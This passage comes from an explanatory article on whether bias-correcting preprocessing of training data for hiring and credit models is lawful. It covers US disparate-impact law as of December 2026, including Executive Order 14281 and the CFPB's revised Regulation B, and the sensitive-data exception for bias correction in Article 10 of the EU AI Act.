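Reweighing still assigns weights to people's records by race or sex, and its purpose is to change how many members of each group the classifier selects. A rejected applicant from group A could argue that they would have been selected if the employer had not used race in training. Massaging is even harder to defend because it changes individual labels based on group membership. *Ricci* doesn't settle whether using race or sex only in training is lawful, because the case was about discarding existing results.

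The choice of method affects both accuracy and the risk of treating applicants differently by group. An employer that adds a better test for everyone, or drops an uninformative requirement, can use group membership only to measure the results, while one that reweighs the data also uses it to build the classifier. Keeping the classifier group-blind may be worth the extra loss of accuracy if it avoids this difference in treatment.

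### US law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that impose this liability, including Title VII, and to review their pending cases. It also tells the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

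The stated argument against disparate-impact liability is that it pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results to avoid lawsuits. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. Both positions are relevant to preprocessing because an employer may adopt it to avoid a disparate impact, and it uses group membership to do so.

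An executive order can't repeal a statute. The disparate-impact provisions of Title VII remain in force, so applicants and employees can still sue even if the federal government doesn't. (The same order asks for guidance on giving people without a college education equal access to jobs, which would also discourage employers from using something like the degree rule.)

Agencies have more freedom to change their own regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal funding. The change, which took effect on 10 December 2025, matters mainly for government enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs couldn't enforce those rules. The Department of Transportation has since made the same change.

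The government's position on measuring disparities is less clear. Guidance from the Attorney General in July 2025 recommended that recipients of federal funding evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that this guidance is in tension with the new rule.

The change for lenders is larger. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For almost 50 years the regulation had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, on the grounds that the Act contains no language about the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents submitted most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, and many argued that the effects test was especially important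 for finding discrimination by complex AI systems.

Under the revised regulation, neutral criteria are illegal only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. This could be a problem for preprocessing, because a lender that reweighs its data to approve more applicants from one group might have to explain why it did not intend to advantage that group. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a credit-scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable, which rules out separate thresholds by race or sex. Lenders also face limits on collecting and using information about protected characteristics.

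The revised rule has been in force since 21 July 2026, but a court may still overturn it. *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) reports that the CFPB was sued in May by two advocacy groups and two companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in their models. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The two sides will submit written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal, according to a later article (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

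Lenders still have reasons to check for disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders not to abandon their analysis. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, also have strict rules against discrimination, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A national lender may therefore need to limit disparate impact in one state while avoiding anything federal officials would consider disparate treatment.

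### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Preprocessing requires data on the protected attribute, and European privacy law restricts some of the most relevant kinds, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

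To use the exception, the provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. It must also record why it needed the data. Sex and age are not among the specially restricted categories, so a provider correcting for those needs only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data.

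In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, where this is necessary and proportionate. Anyone relying on the wider version should first check the current text of the Act. The exception covers only the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. European discrimination law still determines whether a company may treat applicants differently afterwards.
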